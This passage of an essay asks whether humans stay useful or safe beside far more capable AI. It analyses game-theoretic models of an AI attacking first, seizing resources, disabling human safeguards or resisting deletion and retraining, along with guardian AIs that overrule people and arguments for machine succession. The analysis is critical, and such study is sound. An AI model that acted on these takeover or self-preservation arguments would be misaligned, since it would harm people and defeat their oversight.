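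Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test the AI alone (reviewed in Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*). The AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and one radiologist with the AI found 1.04 times as many. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore raised the number of cancers found by about 6%, though part of that gain may be what any extra reader would add, since two readers have two chances to notice a tumour.

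Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that AI is suitable as a second reader but not as a replacement for radiologists, partly because its accuracy differs so much between studies that good results in one screening programme don't guarantee good results in another. People can therefore do something useful by checking whether the machine works locally before relying on it, a job that depends little on reading scans better than it does.

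### Teams that beat both members

Some newer studies do find that people add something. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a standard formula suggested how much stock to order, and then a person, a language model, or the model followed by a person made the final decision. Averaged over three test problems, the model followed by a person scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the better of the other two arrangements, which scored 0.484. The difference was statistically significant.

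The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a much larger comparison, with over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups of AI models did better than 85% of the human diagnosticians. Mixed groups of people and models did better still, because people and models made different kinds of mistakes, and when the models failed, a person often knew the answer. The researchers simulated the groups by combining diagnoses that people and models had made separately. The models were from the generation of ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.

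The advantage was largest on open-ended questions, which suggests a way around the problem of knowing when to overrule. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, but there are thousands of possible diagnoses, so two wrong ones will rarely match unless something misled both parties in the same way. When a doctor and a machine independently name the same disease, they are probably both right, and nobody has to decide which of them to trust. If two machines disagree and a doctor agrees with one of them, the doctor's answer is good evidence about which machine is right, even if the doctor is less accurate than either.

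The doctor adds value here by making different mistakes from the machines, not by being better than them. That value lasts until somebody builds another machine whose mistakes are just as different.

### Errors that people would not make

Current AI still makes some mistakes that look absurd to people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test of 544 simple questions around such mistakes. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The test includes a question only if at least one AI model got it wrong at least once and at least three out of four people solved the original question in its group.

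On a test that favours people, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. People working alone with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

But people and models made mistakes on different kinds of questions. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but the models almost always got it right. The models had some of their worst results in counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Perception errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. On such questions a person may also know when to overrule the model, because they can check its answer themselves, for example by recounting the objects.

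The top models did less well when they had to be consistent. They got all four variants right four times each in only 85.8% of the groups on average. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from answers that changed from one try to the next. Running the model several times and comparing its answers would catch many of these without a human checker.

Different models can also make up for one another's errors. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares people with AI models on questions about images. Of 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strong models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash missed only 28 questions that people as a group got right, while every model got between 32 and 71 right that people missed. A second model of a different make could therefore make many of the corrections that a person makes now, as long as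 there was a way to tell which model to believe.

### Judging research

People might keep an advantage for longer in deciding what is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' preferences were strong and confident. The best model chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's margin of error was about 10 points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing.

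*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a similar weakness in proposing new research. AI agents read a field's literature up to 2025 and wrote over 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with the papers researchers in that field published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions that people went on to pursue, but much worse at turning them into concrete plans.

Both tests use human opinion as the standard. If a machine had better judgement than the researchers, it would lose marks in TASTE every time it was right and they were wrong. IdeaTaste partly meets this objection, because experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also rated the AI proposals lower, above all on their chance of success. The proposals furthest from anything people had published did worst, so they were probably not brilliant ideas that people had overlooked. Still, the experts could be wrong too.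 Carrying out both sets of proposals would be a fairer test, but it would cost far more.

If the results hold up, researchers currently have better taste than AI in choosing problems. AI has still found proofs that nobody had found before, for problems that people chose.

### Joining the machine

If people eventually can no longer help the machine from outside, they might become part of it. Kurzweil expects them to do this by extending their brains into the cloud.

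Brain implants in 2026 are very far from this. Most are experimental medical devices that let paralysed people move a cursor or turn their attempted speech into words. The implant that the company Neuralink first put into a patient in 2024 has 1,024 electrodes, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Most of these devices also read signals from the brain but send little back, whereas Kurzweil's extension would need to send a great deal of information in both directions.

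More electrodes might not be enough, because the brain also has to make sense of the signals. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts the optic nerve and reconnects its roughly one million fibres in a random order. LeCun, who proposed it, argues that even an infant's brain would never learn to see as well as usual, though all the information would still be there. People do learn to understand speech through cochlear implants, which replace the inner ear's signals with a much cruder version. But those implants roughly keep the ear's natural order of high and low notes, and thoughts in the cloud have no natural order for an implant to copy.

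### The bottleneck argument

Yampolskiy thinks merging people with machines would fail even if the engineering worked. By AGI he means a machine that can learn anything any agent can learn, which is much closer to a machine of unlimited capability than to what most people mean by AGI. Human abilities are a subset of that machine's abilities, so a person contributes nothing to it. As the machine improves, the human part becomes a "useless bottleneck" and eventually loses control, perhaps without anyone openly deciding to remove it.

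As a machine gets faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a machine needs an hour of computing for a job and must stop 100 times for a person to approve the next step, which takes a minute each time. The job takes 160 minutes. If the machine becomes 1,000 times faster, its own work takes only 3.6 seconds, but the job still takes 100 minutes. An equally fast machine that didn't need approval would finish more than 1,600 times as fast. Implants might shorten the time it takes to show the person each question, but not the time the person takes to think about it.

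People under this pressure would probably start approving the machine's steps without reading them long before anyone removed people from the process. They would still be attached to the machine but would not decide anything.

The argument has two gaps. First, a machine that can learn everything may not have done so yet, so a person might still know things it doesn't. Second, a person who adds nothing will be removed only if somebody prefers the faster result to keeping them, and the decision may well be theirs. They might choose to stay involved, just as some people climb a mountain on foot when they could take a helicopter. Removal becomes likely when merged people compete with machines, or with one another, for something they can't do without.

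### Supplying the goals

The usual reply to Yampolskiy is that the human part of the combined mind supplies the goals. A passenger who gives a taxi driver an address adds nothing to the driving and doesn't slow it down, but without the passenger the trip would have no purpose. In the same way, a person could choose the combined mind's goals and leave the thinking to the machine.

This largely answers the complaint about speed, because setting a goal once takes far less time than approving every step. It also makes the merger less important, since someone who only sets goals could do so by talking. Whether the machine will keep pursuing those goals is the alignment problem again, which an implant doesn't solve.

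An implant could make the problem worse, because a device that can write to the brain as well as read from it can change what the person wants. Suppose a goal is difficult to achieve, and the machine adjusts the person until they no longer care about it. The person would still be supplying the goals, but the machine would have chosen them. Even without implants, people don't set all the goals. Catalini and colleagues expect AI systems that plan and act for themselves to take over more of the judgement that economists' models reserve for people. Most large goals contain many smaller choices, and whoever makes those choices largely determines what "a good school" or "a fair settlement" means in practice.

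### Copying a mind, and whether the person survives

A more radical form of merger would be to scan a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Nobody knows how to do this for a person. In 2024 researchers published a map of all the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 600,000 times as many, and a map of connections leaves out much of what determines how the neurons behave. Genewein and colleagues list uploading human brains among the things that even a superintelligence might not manage.

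If it did work, a copy could think much faster than a brain. At 1,000 times human speed, it would get through the 100 approvals in the earlier example in six seconds. But it would have the same judgement as the original, so a copy of someone who is right 80% of the time would still be wrong in most of its disagreements with a machine that is right 99% of the time. To contribute, copied people would have to improve themselves, perhaps beyond recognition.

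It is unclear whether a person copied into a computer would have survived. On one view, a person is a living human animal, so a copy is somebody else, however similar. On another, a person continues wherever their memories, character and plans continue in the right way, and a computer could carry those as well as a brain could. The second view has trouble with duplicates. If a scanner makes two copies, they are different people from each other, so they can't both be the original, and neither has the better claim. If the scan leaves the original unharmed, he can meet his copy, but he will still die at the usual time, and few people in his position would take much comfort in the copy.

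The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that identity matters less than people think. In his view, what matters is that someone in the future is psychologically connected to us in the right way, whether or not that person is us. If he was right, being copied might be about as good as surviving. But the connection weakens as the copy changes, and a copy that improved itself enough to be useful to a superintelligence might have about as much in common with the original as an adult has with a newborn.

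Gradual merger avoids duplicates but makes the outcome harder to judge. Suppose someone adds machine parts over many years until 99.9% of their thinking happens outside the brain, and then the brain dies. If the person by then consisted mostly of the machine parts, losing the brain would be like losing a small piece of oneself, and Yampolskiy's removal of the human part would do little harm. If the person was in the brain all along, they would die an ordinary death, and the remaining machine would have their memories without being them. Brain scans and interviews can't distinguish between these two cases, because the machine would sincerely report having survived in both.

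Merger would also not help people who refused it or couldn't afford it. They would live beside merged minds as far above them in ability as the machine, and could add no more to those minds than to the machine.

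## Whether a far stronger machine would keep an agreement with people

The other form of the cooperative reply is that a machine with no need of people's help might still keep an agreement that protects them, either because breaking it would leave the machine worse off or because it cared about people. Caring could remain a reason to keep the agreement even as the machine grew stronger and self-interest gave it less reason to do so.

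### Why each side might strike first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a conflict between people and a roughly human-level AI whose goals differ from theirs. Each side can leave the other alone or attack it, which means trying to destroy or permanently disempower it.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
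| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI leaves people alone, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. So whatever the AI does, people do better by attacking, and the same is true for the AI. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

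An attack by people on an AI might look like ordinary business. Under current law a company owns its AI, and the company will want to switch off or retrain a system that only partly shares its goals, just as it would replace any faulty program. Either step would end whatever the AI was trying to achieve. The company benefits from the replacement, but everyone may suffer if the AI fights back.

Threats of punishment wouldn't deter an AI that already expects its owners to delete it. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other wouldn't help either, because no court could enforce it and the side that was destroyed couldn't sue.

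### Trade instead of a treaty

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI could then sell someone a vaccine design for computing time. Courts can enforce a deal of that size, and both sides gain. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

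This calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more deals are needed, but that isn't always true. If each deal is worth 5% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 60. The result depends on how quickly the deals follow one another. If the two sides discount the future by 5% a *year*, trade can be worth more than 5,000 as long as they make at least 86 deals a year. A real economy would easily manage that many, but the exact number means little because the payoffs are invented.

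Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, each side should attack if it expects the other to. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better bet only when the other side is more than 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. If it is worth 5,001, only slightly more than a surprise attack, the threshold rises to about 99.9%.

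To build that trust, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough for people to take everything the AIs produce. Giving up that income would show that people meant to cooperate, which a promise alone would not.

There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases violence harmed everyone involved, which might not be true of a war between people and a much stronger machine.

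### When peace pays

A purely self-interested machine will keep the peace if

v / (1 − d) > G − C

Here v is what the machine gains from trade each year, and d is its discount factor, or how much it values something due next year compared with the same thing now. G is what it would gain by seizing everything people have, and C is what it would lose in the conflict, including the risk of defeat. The left side is the value of trading forever, v + vd + vd² + ….

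Suppose v is 1, d is 0.95 and G is 100. Trade is then worth 20.

| Cost of conflict (C) | Value of seizure (G − C) | Value of trade | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 20 | Keeps the peace |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | Has no preference |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | Seizes everything |

If G is a fixed prize, a more patient machine is safer because it cares more about future trade. But land and power stations go on producing after someone seizes them, so patience also makes seizing them more valuable. If G is worth 100 to a machine with a discount factor of 0.95, it is equivalent to 5 a year. To a machine with a discount factor of 0.99, 5 a year is worth 500, while trade is worth only 100. With C at 90, seizure is worth 410 to the patient machine, so it attacks where the impatient one would have kept the peace. Salib and Goldstein's model leaves this out because it treats the winnings from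 an attack as a single payment but lets trade continue indefinitely. A war that did permanent damage would deter a patient machine more, since the losses would continue too.

As the machine becomes more capable, both v and C tend towards zero. It gains less from trade, as in the cooking example, and loses less in a conflict because it is more likely to win and can win with less destruction. Once v and C are both zero, the machine has a reason to break the agreement if it would gain anything by doing so.

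Salib and Goldstein accept this and write that at the limit "no human-AI cooperation is possible". They add that a machine would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, able to win so quickly and with so little loss that people couldn't destroy their own resources to spite it. That is a good reason to think agreements could work with machines moderately stronger than people, but the extreme claim is about the kind of machine they exclude. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* excludes it too, because models of strategic conflict don't apply to "humans who step on ant-hills".

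Salib and Goldstein also doubt that it would be enough to give AIs bare protections, such as a right not to be deleted. These protections would burden people and give them nothing in return, so AIs would expect people to withdraw them. But if a machine had unbounded capability, people would be the ones with bare protections and nothing to offer, so by the same reasoning they should expect a self-interested machine to withdraw those protections.

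### A bargain with a growing power

A moderately strong machine may become stronger. Goldstein examines this with a standard model from the study of war, in which fighting destroys things both sides want. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40%, so both would do better to split the resources equally without fighting.

Such a bargain can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win a war. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 56% of what they are dividing, and there isn't enough to satisfy both. This is a serious danger with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before.

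A bargain can also fail when everyone agrees about the odds but expects them to change. Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of winning this year and a 90% chance next year, and that a war would permanently destroy a fifth of all resources. People who fight now can expect 72% of the resources each year, or 144% of one year's total. If they wait, they might keep everything this year, but next year the machine could expect 72% from a war and would accept no less. That leaves people 28%, for a total of 128%. So they do better by attacking now, and the machine may anticipate this and attack first. Both sides would prefer a deal in which the machine took only 30% next year, but people would have no reason to believe it would stop there.

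Goldstein therefore suggests capping improvements in AI capability. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to own property and make contracts, but not the right to improve or copy themselves freely. These limits might keep an agreement stable, but they would do so by preventing the machine from ever reaching unlimited capability.

Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, warns that an AGI and humanity could each be at the other's mercy, which could lead to all-out war. He argues that trying to keep the AGI under control might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. He proposes that humanity surrender instead, as long as the AGI is reasonably likely to want cooperation. Surrender would remove the AGI's reason to fear people, but it would also leave them without the means to resist if they had misjudged it.

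The war he describes requires both sides to be vulnerable, so it is a danger only before a machine reaches unbounded capability.

### A peace modelled on Kant

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, call surrender "far too pessimistic". They object that Totschnig models the situation as a game in which each side moves only once, so people have no chance to show they are willing to cooperate. They propose a peace contract based on Immanuel Kant's essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant distinguished an armistice, which lasts only while it suits both sides, from a real peace, in which each side recognises the other's rights and considers itself bound by them.

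Mossakowski and Grass want developers to make such a peace possible by treating AI somewhat as good parents treat a child. Developers would start with firm guidance, then negotiate more freedom as the AI showed it could cooperate. Mossakowski and Grass hope the AI would adopt good values as its own and keep them even when nobody could force it to.

Mossakowski and Grass concede that people can't enforce any balance once AI surpasses them, so the contract would matter much less than the machine's character. Kant's states, by contrast, could hurt one another. He expected the costs of war and the benefits of commerce to push them towards peace even if their rulers were not especially good. Neither pressure would affect a machine that could win a war without losses and didn't need to trade.

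Their proposal also includes "surprising" AIs with human creativity and emotion, so that AIs have a reason to want people around. In the formula, this is an attempt to keep v above zero. It could work if the machine valued surprises because they came from people. A machine that was better at everything and only wanted surprises could produce its own.

Mossakowski and Grass describe one practical example of this kind of upbringing. Cade, an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude, contacted them by email. Over about three months, its operator gave it more freedom through negotiation. Cade also logged occasions when its trained habits conflicted with positions it had written down. By its own account, it kept to its written position once and followed the habit six times without noticing at the time. Seven self-reported cases are very weak evidence, but if the log is accurate, Cade would be an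 unreliable party to a treaty even if it signed in good faith.

### Rivals, early commitments and reputation

People might be safer if there were several powerful machines. *From Conflict to Coexistence* points out that the first truly advanced AI would face particular labs, companies and states rather than a united humanity. It might also face other AIs, and one of them might defend people to stop a rival from taking what those people had. That would raise C even if people themselves were helpless.

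Small countries have sometimes survived this way, but not reliably. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, Britain went to war partly because it had guaranteed Belgian neutrality, and Belgium regained its independence after four years of occupation. But Poland's three powerful neighbours agreed to divide it among themselves, and after 1795 it was gone from the map for more than a century. Rival machines could do the same with Earth, and they might be better than human governments at reaching such agreements. If one machine were more capable than all the others together, they couldn't deter it.

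People could also build in commitments while the machine is still weak. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would hurt an AI much more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. But it deters the machine only as long as the machine needs those chips and can't disable the system. A machine of unbounded capability would be at least as good at disabling such systems as people are at building them, so a commitment would be sure to last only if the machine's goals gave it no reason to remove it.

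Reputation could matter if the machine expected to deal with other powers later, perhaps machines built elsewhere, because they might trust it less if it had broken its word to people. But they might care only about how it treated those who could retaliate. The United States broke many treaties with Native American nations, and European governments kept making treaties with it. Reputation would be a stronger motive for a machine that feared meeting something as far beyond it as it was beyond people. A machine of unbounded capability could meet an equal but never a superior, though it might wonder whether someone was secretly testing it.

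### A guardian

If self-interest can't protect people from such a machine, its values have to. The best-known recent proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that trying to dominate a more intelligent machine would not work, and that a baby's control over its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

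The example of a mother and her baby shows that a stronger being can put a weaker one first without getting anything in return or fearing retaliation. In the formula, G would be negative for a machine that cared about people in this way, because seizing what they needed would make things worse by its own standards. It would keep the peace even if v and C were both zero.

But evolution gave mothers their instincts because babies carry their genes, and machines have no such history. Developers would have to train the instinct into a machine, and they would face the usual difficulty of giving it the goals they intend. Maternal care is also selective. A bear that defends her own cubs may kill another animal's young to feed them, so developers would have to make sure the machine cared about everyone.

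The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, thought Hinton's proposal framed the problem the wrong way and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. LeCun said he had long argued for something similar, but he wanted obedience to people built in alongside empathy. Obedience and care can conflict, because a mother who loves her child will take a knife away even if the child wants to keep it. A machine that knew much more than people might see danger in much of what they wanted to do, and overrule them for the same reason.

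So people might be safe but have no say. A kind guardian could let them vote, run their towns and make their own mistakes, but it could also stop whenever it judged that stopping would be better for them. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that someone with a kind master is still not free, because their choices depend on the master's permission. By that standard, people under a guardian would be unfree even if it never interfered.

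The guardian might value people's freedom so much that it would never want to overrule them. Their lives could be much as they are now, or better, and many people might not mind that it could take over. It would be reasonable to prefer this to extinction and still object to anyone building such a guardian without asking people first. Unlike most children with their parents, people might never outgrow the guardian's control.

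### Not building the machine

Aguirre opposes building such a machine, even a kind one. He thinks the danger lies in combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A system with only one or two of these properties can still be very useful. A program that designs proteins better than any chemist, for example, doesn't need to make plans of its own or know how to run a company.

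He would therefore have companies build "Tool AI", which people can control to a degree that matches its power. Besides the limits on compute, he proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so their developers would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would get some legal protection, giving companies a reason to build those instead. Nobody could develop or release the most capable systems without guarantees that they were safe and controllable.

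The distinction between tools and agents may be hard to maintain. A customer can connect several tools to a program that decides which to use next, and the combination may be more autonomous than any of its parts. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that autonomy lagged behind AI's other abilities, but the strongest systems now carry out long tasks on their own.

Limits on compute would also weaken as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, after ten years a system within a fixed limit could do what had once taken about a thousand times that much compute. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and governments would have to keep agreeing to each reduction while some suspected others of cheating.

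These difficulties are serious, but the proposal has an advantage over any agreement with a finished machine. Its parties would be governments and companies, which can inspect one another's data centres and impose penalties, and which would lose a great deal if the agreement failed. Aguirre accepts that humanity may one day lift the ban and build more powerful and independent systems, perhaps as "wise and powerful benefactors", but only once people know how to do it safely and have made the decision together.

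## Whether human qualities must be useful to be worth keeping

People who give the cooperative reply rarely specify which human qualities they want to keep. The usual candidates are consciousness, emotion, having a body, creativity, moral judgment and relationships. For each, it matters whether a machine could have it too and whether people must be the best at it for it to have any worth.

| Quality | Could a machine have it? | Do people have to be the best at it? |
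|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Nobody knows | No |
| Emotion | It can act as if it had emotions, but it feels them only if it is conscious | No |
| Having a body | A robot has one, though not a living one | Only to sell physical work |
| Creativity | Yes, judging by results such as new proofs | Only to sell the results |
| Moral judgment | Perhaps | To advise others, mostly; to run their own lives, no |
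| Relationships | It could have its own, but not yours | No |

Consciousness here means having experiences, such as feeling pain or tasting coffee. A headache hurts even if other creatures have worse ones. Creative work can be valued for who made it, although creativity looks more competitive than consciousness. Parents put a child's drawing on the fridge because the child made it, even though they could have printed a better picture. A machine can't be sorry on your behalf, though it might give excellent advice about how to apologise to a friend.

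Most of the qualities that people cite as distinctively human don't lose their value when something else has more of them, so defending human distinctiveness may not require finding a quality that machines will never have. Many defenders still look for one, which is risky, since creativity used to be a favourite example of what machines would never have.

### A nervous system as the difference

In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at almost everything but argues that people will still have one advantage, their central nervous system. It lets them feel fear, pain and love throughout the body, so they understand what their actions do to others. Stewart thinks that only beings with this understanding can develop a lasting ethics and are fit to lead. In Stewart's view, an AI could imitate sympathy only as a psychopath does,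 and would always be "one processing cycle away" from abandoning the imitation.

Stewart expects machines to become conscious in the sense of being aware of themselves and trying to control their future. Without a nervous system, though, they would not feel anything, so permanently erasing one might be a great loss but would not be immoral.

The argument fails if machines can come to have what a nervous system provides. Stewart replies that nobody can manufacture or simulate one, and estimates that duplicating the knowledge accumulated through evolution would take a computer at least as large as the solar system, running for several hundred million years. But that estimate is for repeating evolution, and copying its result doesn't require repeating it, just as a printer can reproduce *Hamlet* without living through Shakespeare's life. Copying a nervous system is vastly harder than copying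 a play, and perhaps nobody will ever do it, but the difficulty doesn't come from how long nervous systems took to evolve.

Stewart also grants that a being grown from an embryo would have everything that matters. Machines might one day contain living nerve cells too. In 2022, researchers in Melbourne reported that neurons in a dish had learned to play a crude version of the video game Pong. Those neurons could not provide moral leadership, but the experiment shows that a device can be partly alive.

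The argument linking feeling to ethics is weaker than the biology. The few people born unable to feel pain can still learn that it is wrong to burn someone, and many people with healthy nervous systems have organised massacres. Stewart cites research that links low sensitivity to pain with callousness, but the link is only a tendency.

The argument also makes people's position depend on being better than machines at something, in this case ethics. If a machine turned out to be more reliably kind, people would lose their claim to lead the universe. They would still have a right to go on living, because that right doesn't depend on being the best candidate to lead.

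### Means and ends

Something has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else, and final value if it is good for its own sake. A painkiller has instrumental value, and being free of pain has final value. Many things have both. You enjoy a friend's company, and the friend may also help you move house.

Being outperformed threatens only a thing's instrumental value, which is its value as a way to get something else. When a better painkiller comes out, you have no reason to keep taking the old one. But you want to be free of pain for its own sake, so a better way to get something else can't make that freedom obsolete.

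Some things are also irreplaceable because they are valuable for their own sake and that value depends on their history. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1983 that something can be valuable for its own sake because of how it is related to other things. A jeweller could make a finer copy of your wedding ring, but it wouldn't be the ring you were married with. The philosopher G. A. Cohen used a similar idea in a general defence of keeping existing things. He held that people value particular things as well as the amount of value in them, so they have a reason to keep a good thing rather than exchange it for a slightly better one. Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could outweigh this reason. But if this reason applies to old buildings, it applies much more strongly to people.

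Something can be valuable for its own sake and still be lost, as when a fire destroys a great painting. A machine will protect people for their own sake only if it, or whoever directs it, cares about them. Some things that are valuable for their own sake also depend on being useful. A doctor who saves a patient may value having made the difference, and she loses that if a machine would have saved the patient anyway.

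### Life when no effort is necessary

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do in a "solved world", where technology has developed as far as it can and does everything anyone needs. Losing paid work is the milder problem, which he calls shallow redundancy. People would still have exercise, study and raising children. Under deep redundancy, much of that effort would become pointless too. A pill would make people as fit as running does, a machine would put knowledge straight into their brains, and a robot would raise their children better than they could.

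Bostrom lists several sources of value that would remain. Life could be very pleasant, and people could have rich experiences, such as understanding a proof or being moved by music. They could do things for the sake of doing them. They could also adopt goals that only their own effort can meet, such as running a marathon, which people still do even though cars have been faster for over a century. People would also still have ties to traditions and to one another. For example, a robot couldn't take your place if your grandmother wanted you to visit.

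The marathon and the visit are the most useful examples because even a machine of unlimited capability can't run your race for you or be the grandchild who visits. They are exceptions to step (2), which says that the machine would do everything human intelligence does.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them. But he worries that machines will cut the link between human effort and important results such as scientific discoveries. He compares two responses. In the "cyborg utopia", people upgrade themselves to keep up with machines. In the "virtual utopia", they leave the important problems to machines and spend their time on games and other low-stakes activities. He prefers the virtual utopia, partly because a good game still allows for skill, friendship and achievement.

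Many readers will feel that someone who spends thirty years curing a disease has achieved more than someone who spends them on an equally hard puzzle, and in Danaher's world only the puzzle is left. Bernard Suits saw this problem in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which describes a utopia where people only play games. He imagined some utopians who could not bear this life and persuaded themselves that hand-built houses were better and that solved scientific problems needed solving again.

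This loss would be real, but it isn't a reason to keep the disease. A researcher who wanted her patients to stay ill until she could cure them herself would have forgotten that she wanted a cure for their sake.

There is also some evidence that people mind being unneeded less when nobody expects them to work. Using German survey data, the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with life when they officially retired, even though they had no job before or after. Part of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from not working at an age when people are expected to. If so, a society that dropped that expectation might avoid much of the misery. But these retirees lived among people who still worked, so the study doesn't show what would happen if nobody did.

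### The case for succession

Some people accept that human life has final value and still think that machines should replace humanity, because machine lives could have more of it. The argument for this succession view goes roughly as follows:

- What matters is some quality such as happiness, understanding or the ability to grow.
- Machines could have far more of this quality than people.
- Having human DNA is not a morally important difference, just as having a certain skin colour is not.
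- So if people and machines can't both have the future, the machines should get it, and anyone who prefers people is prejudiced.

In a passage quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Moravec wrote that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" and looked forward to a world in which "the children of our minds" would flourish. Richard Sutton, who won computer science's Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, has repeated Moravec's line that machines may "displace us from existence". According to Truthdig, Sutton thinks this succession is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it.

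Sutton, too, compares AIs to children. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that switched off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked how he would feel if AIs decided to wipe out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

Dan Faggella, who researches the AI market, believes people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside, according to Shapiro (2026) in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. Faggella measures worth by "potentia", which Shapiro understands as something like the spark of life. Faggella's own writings connect it with the powers that let living things persist and develop. Shapiro used to hold the succession view and now rejects it, but he still finds the arguments compelling. He points to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which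 classes insects as life that barely learns, people as life that can learn but not redesign its body, and machines as life that could redesign itself completely.

These arguments conflate several claims. If succession were inevitable, resisting it would be futile, but that wouldn't make succession good. Being able to change completely isn't obviously good either, since a machine could change for the worse. Parents have no off switch for a grown son, but the police can stop him if he starts killing people.

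The appeal to happiness is harder to dismiss. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want the greatest total wellbeing, imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. But even if machines would be much happier than people, that is mainly a reason to create them, because removing people would add very little. Suppose people get 1 unit of value from Earth's resources and machines would get 100. If machines also have a billion times Earth's resources elsewhere, they produce 100 billion units there. Replacing people adds 99 units to that, an improvement of about one part in a billion, and only someone determined to maximise the total would kill eight billion people for it.

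Some supporters of succession don't want to maximise anything. A commenter on *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* compares succession to replacing poorer forests with a magnificent one, but wouldn't want to replace every forest on Earth because variety is valuable too. That is a reason to add machines to the world and keep the people. The comparison is also limited because people, unlike trees, can mind being replaced.

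### Whether preferring people is a prejudice

In his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued against people such as Peter Singer, who think that favouring humans over animals just because they are human is "speciesism", a fault like racism.

Williams thought it was a mistake to compare favoring human beings with racism. Racists who had to justify denying black people jobs or the vote falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. "It's a human being" is a reason that doesn't depend on a further claim like that. When people hear that someone is trapped in a burning building, they send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware the person is.

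Singer thinks qualities such as self-awareness should count morally, rather than membership of the human species. Williams asked why those qualities should count. If they count because people admire them, the argument rests on human attitudes, and people also care about human beings. If they count because the universe is simply better with more of them, the argument assumes a cosmic point of view from which some things are important, and Williams did not believe there was one. In a description of the lecture on the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* page, he called his opponents' view a misconception that involves "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

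Supporters of the succession view claim that machines will have more of "what matters," so they also have to explain to whom it matters.

Williams ended with a similar case, in which aliens arrive who are kind, fair and much better than people at running peaceful societies. They conclude that this part of the universe won't improve until humanity has gone. Someone who rejects any special loyalty to human beings might have to agree with them. Williams thought the only question left was "Which side are you on?"

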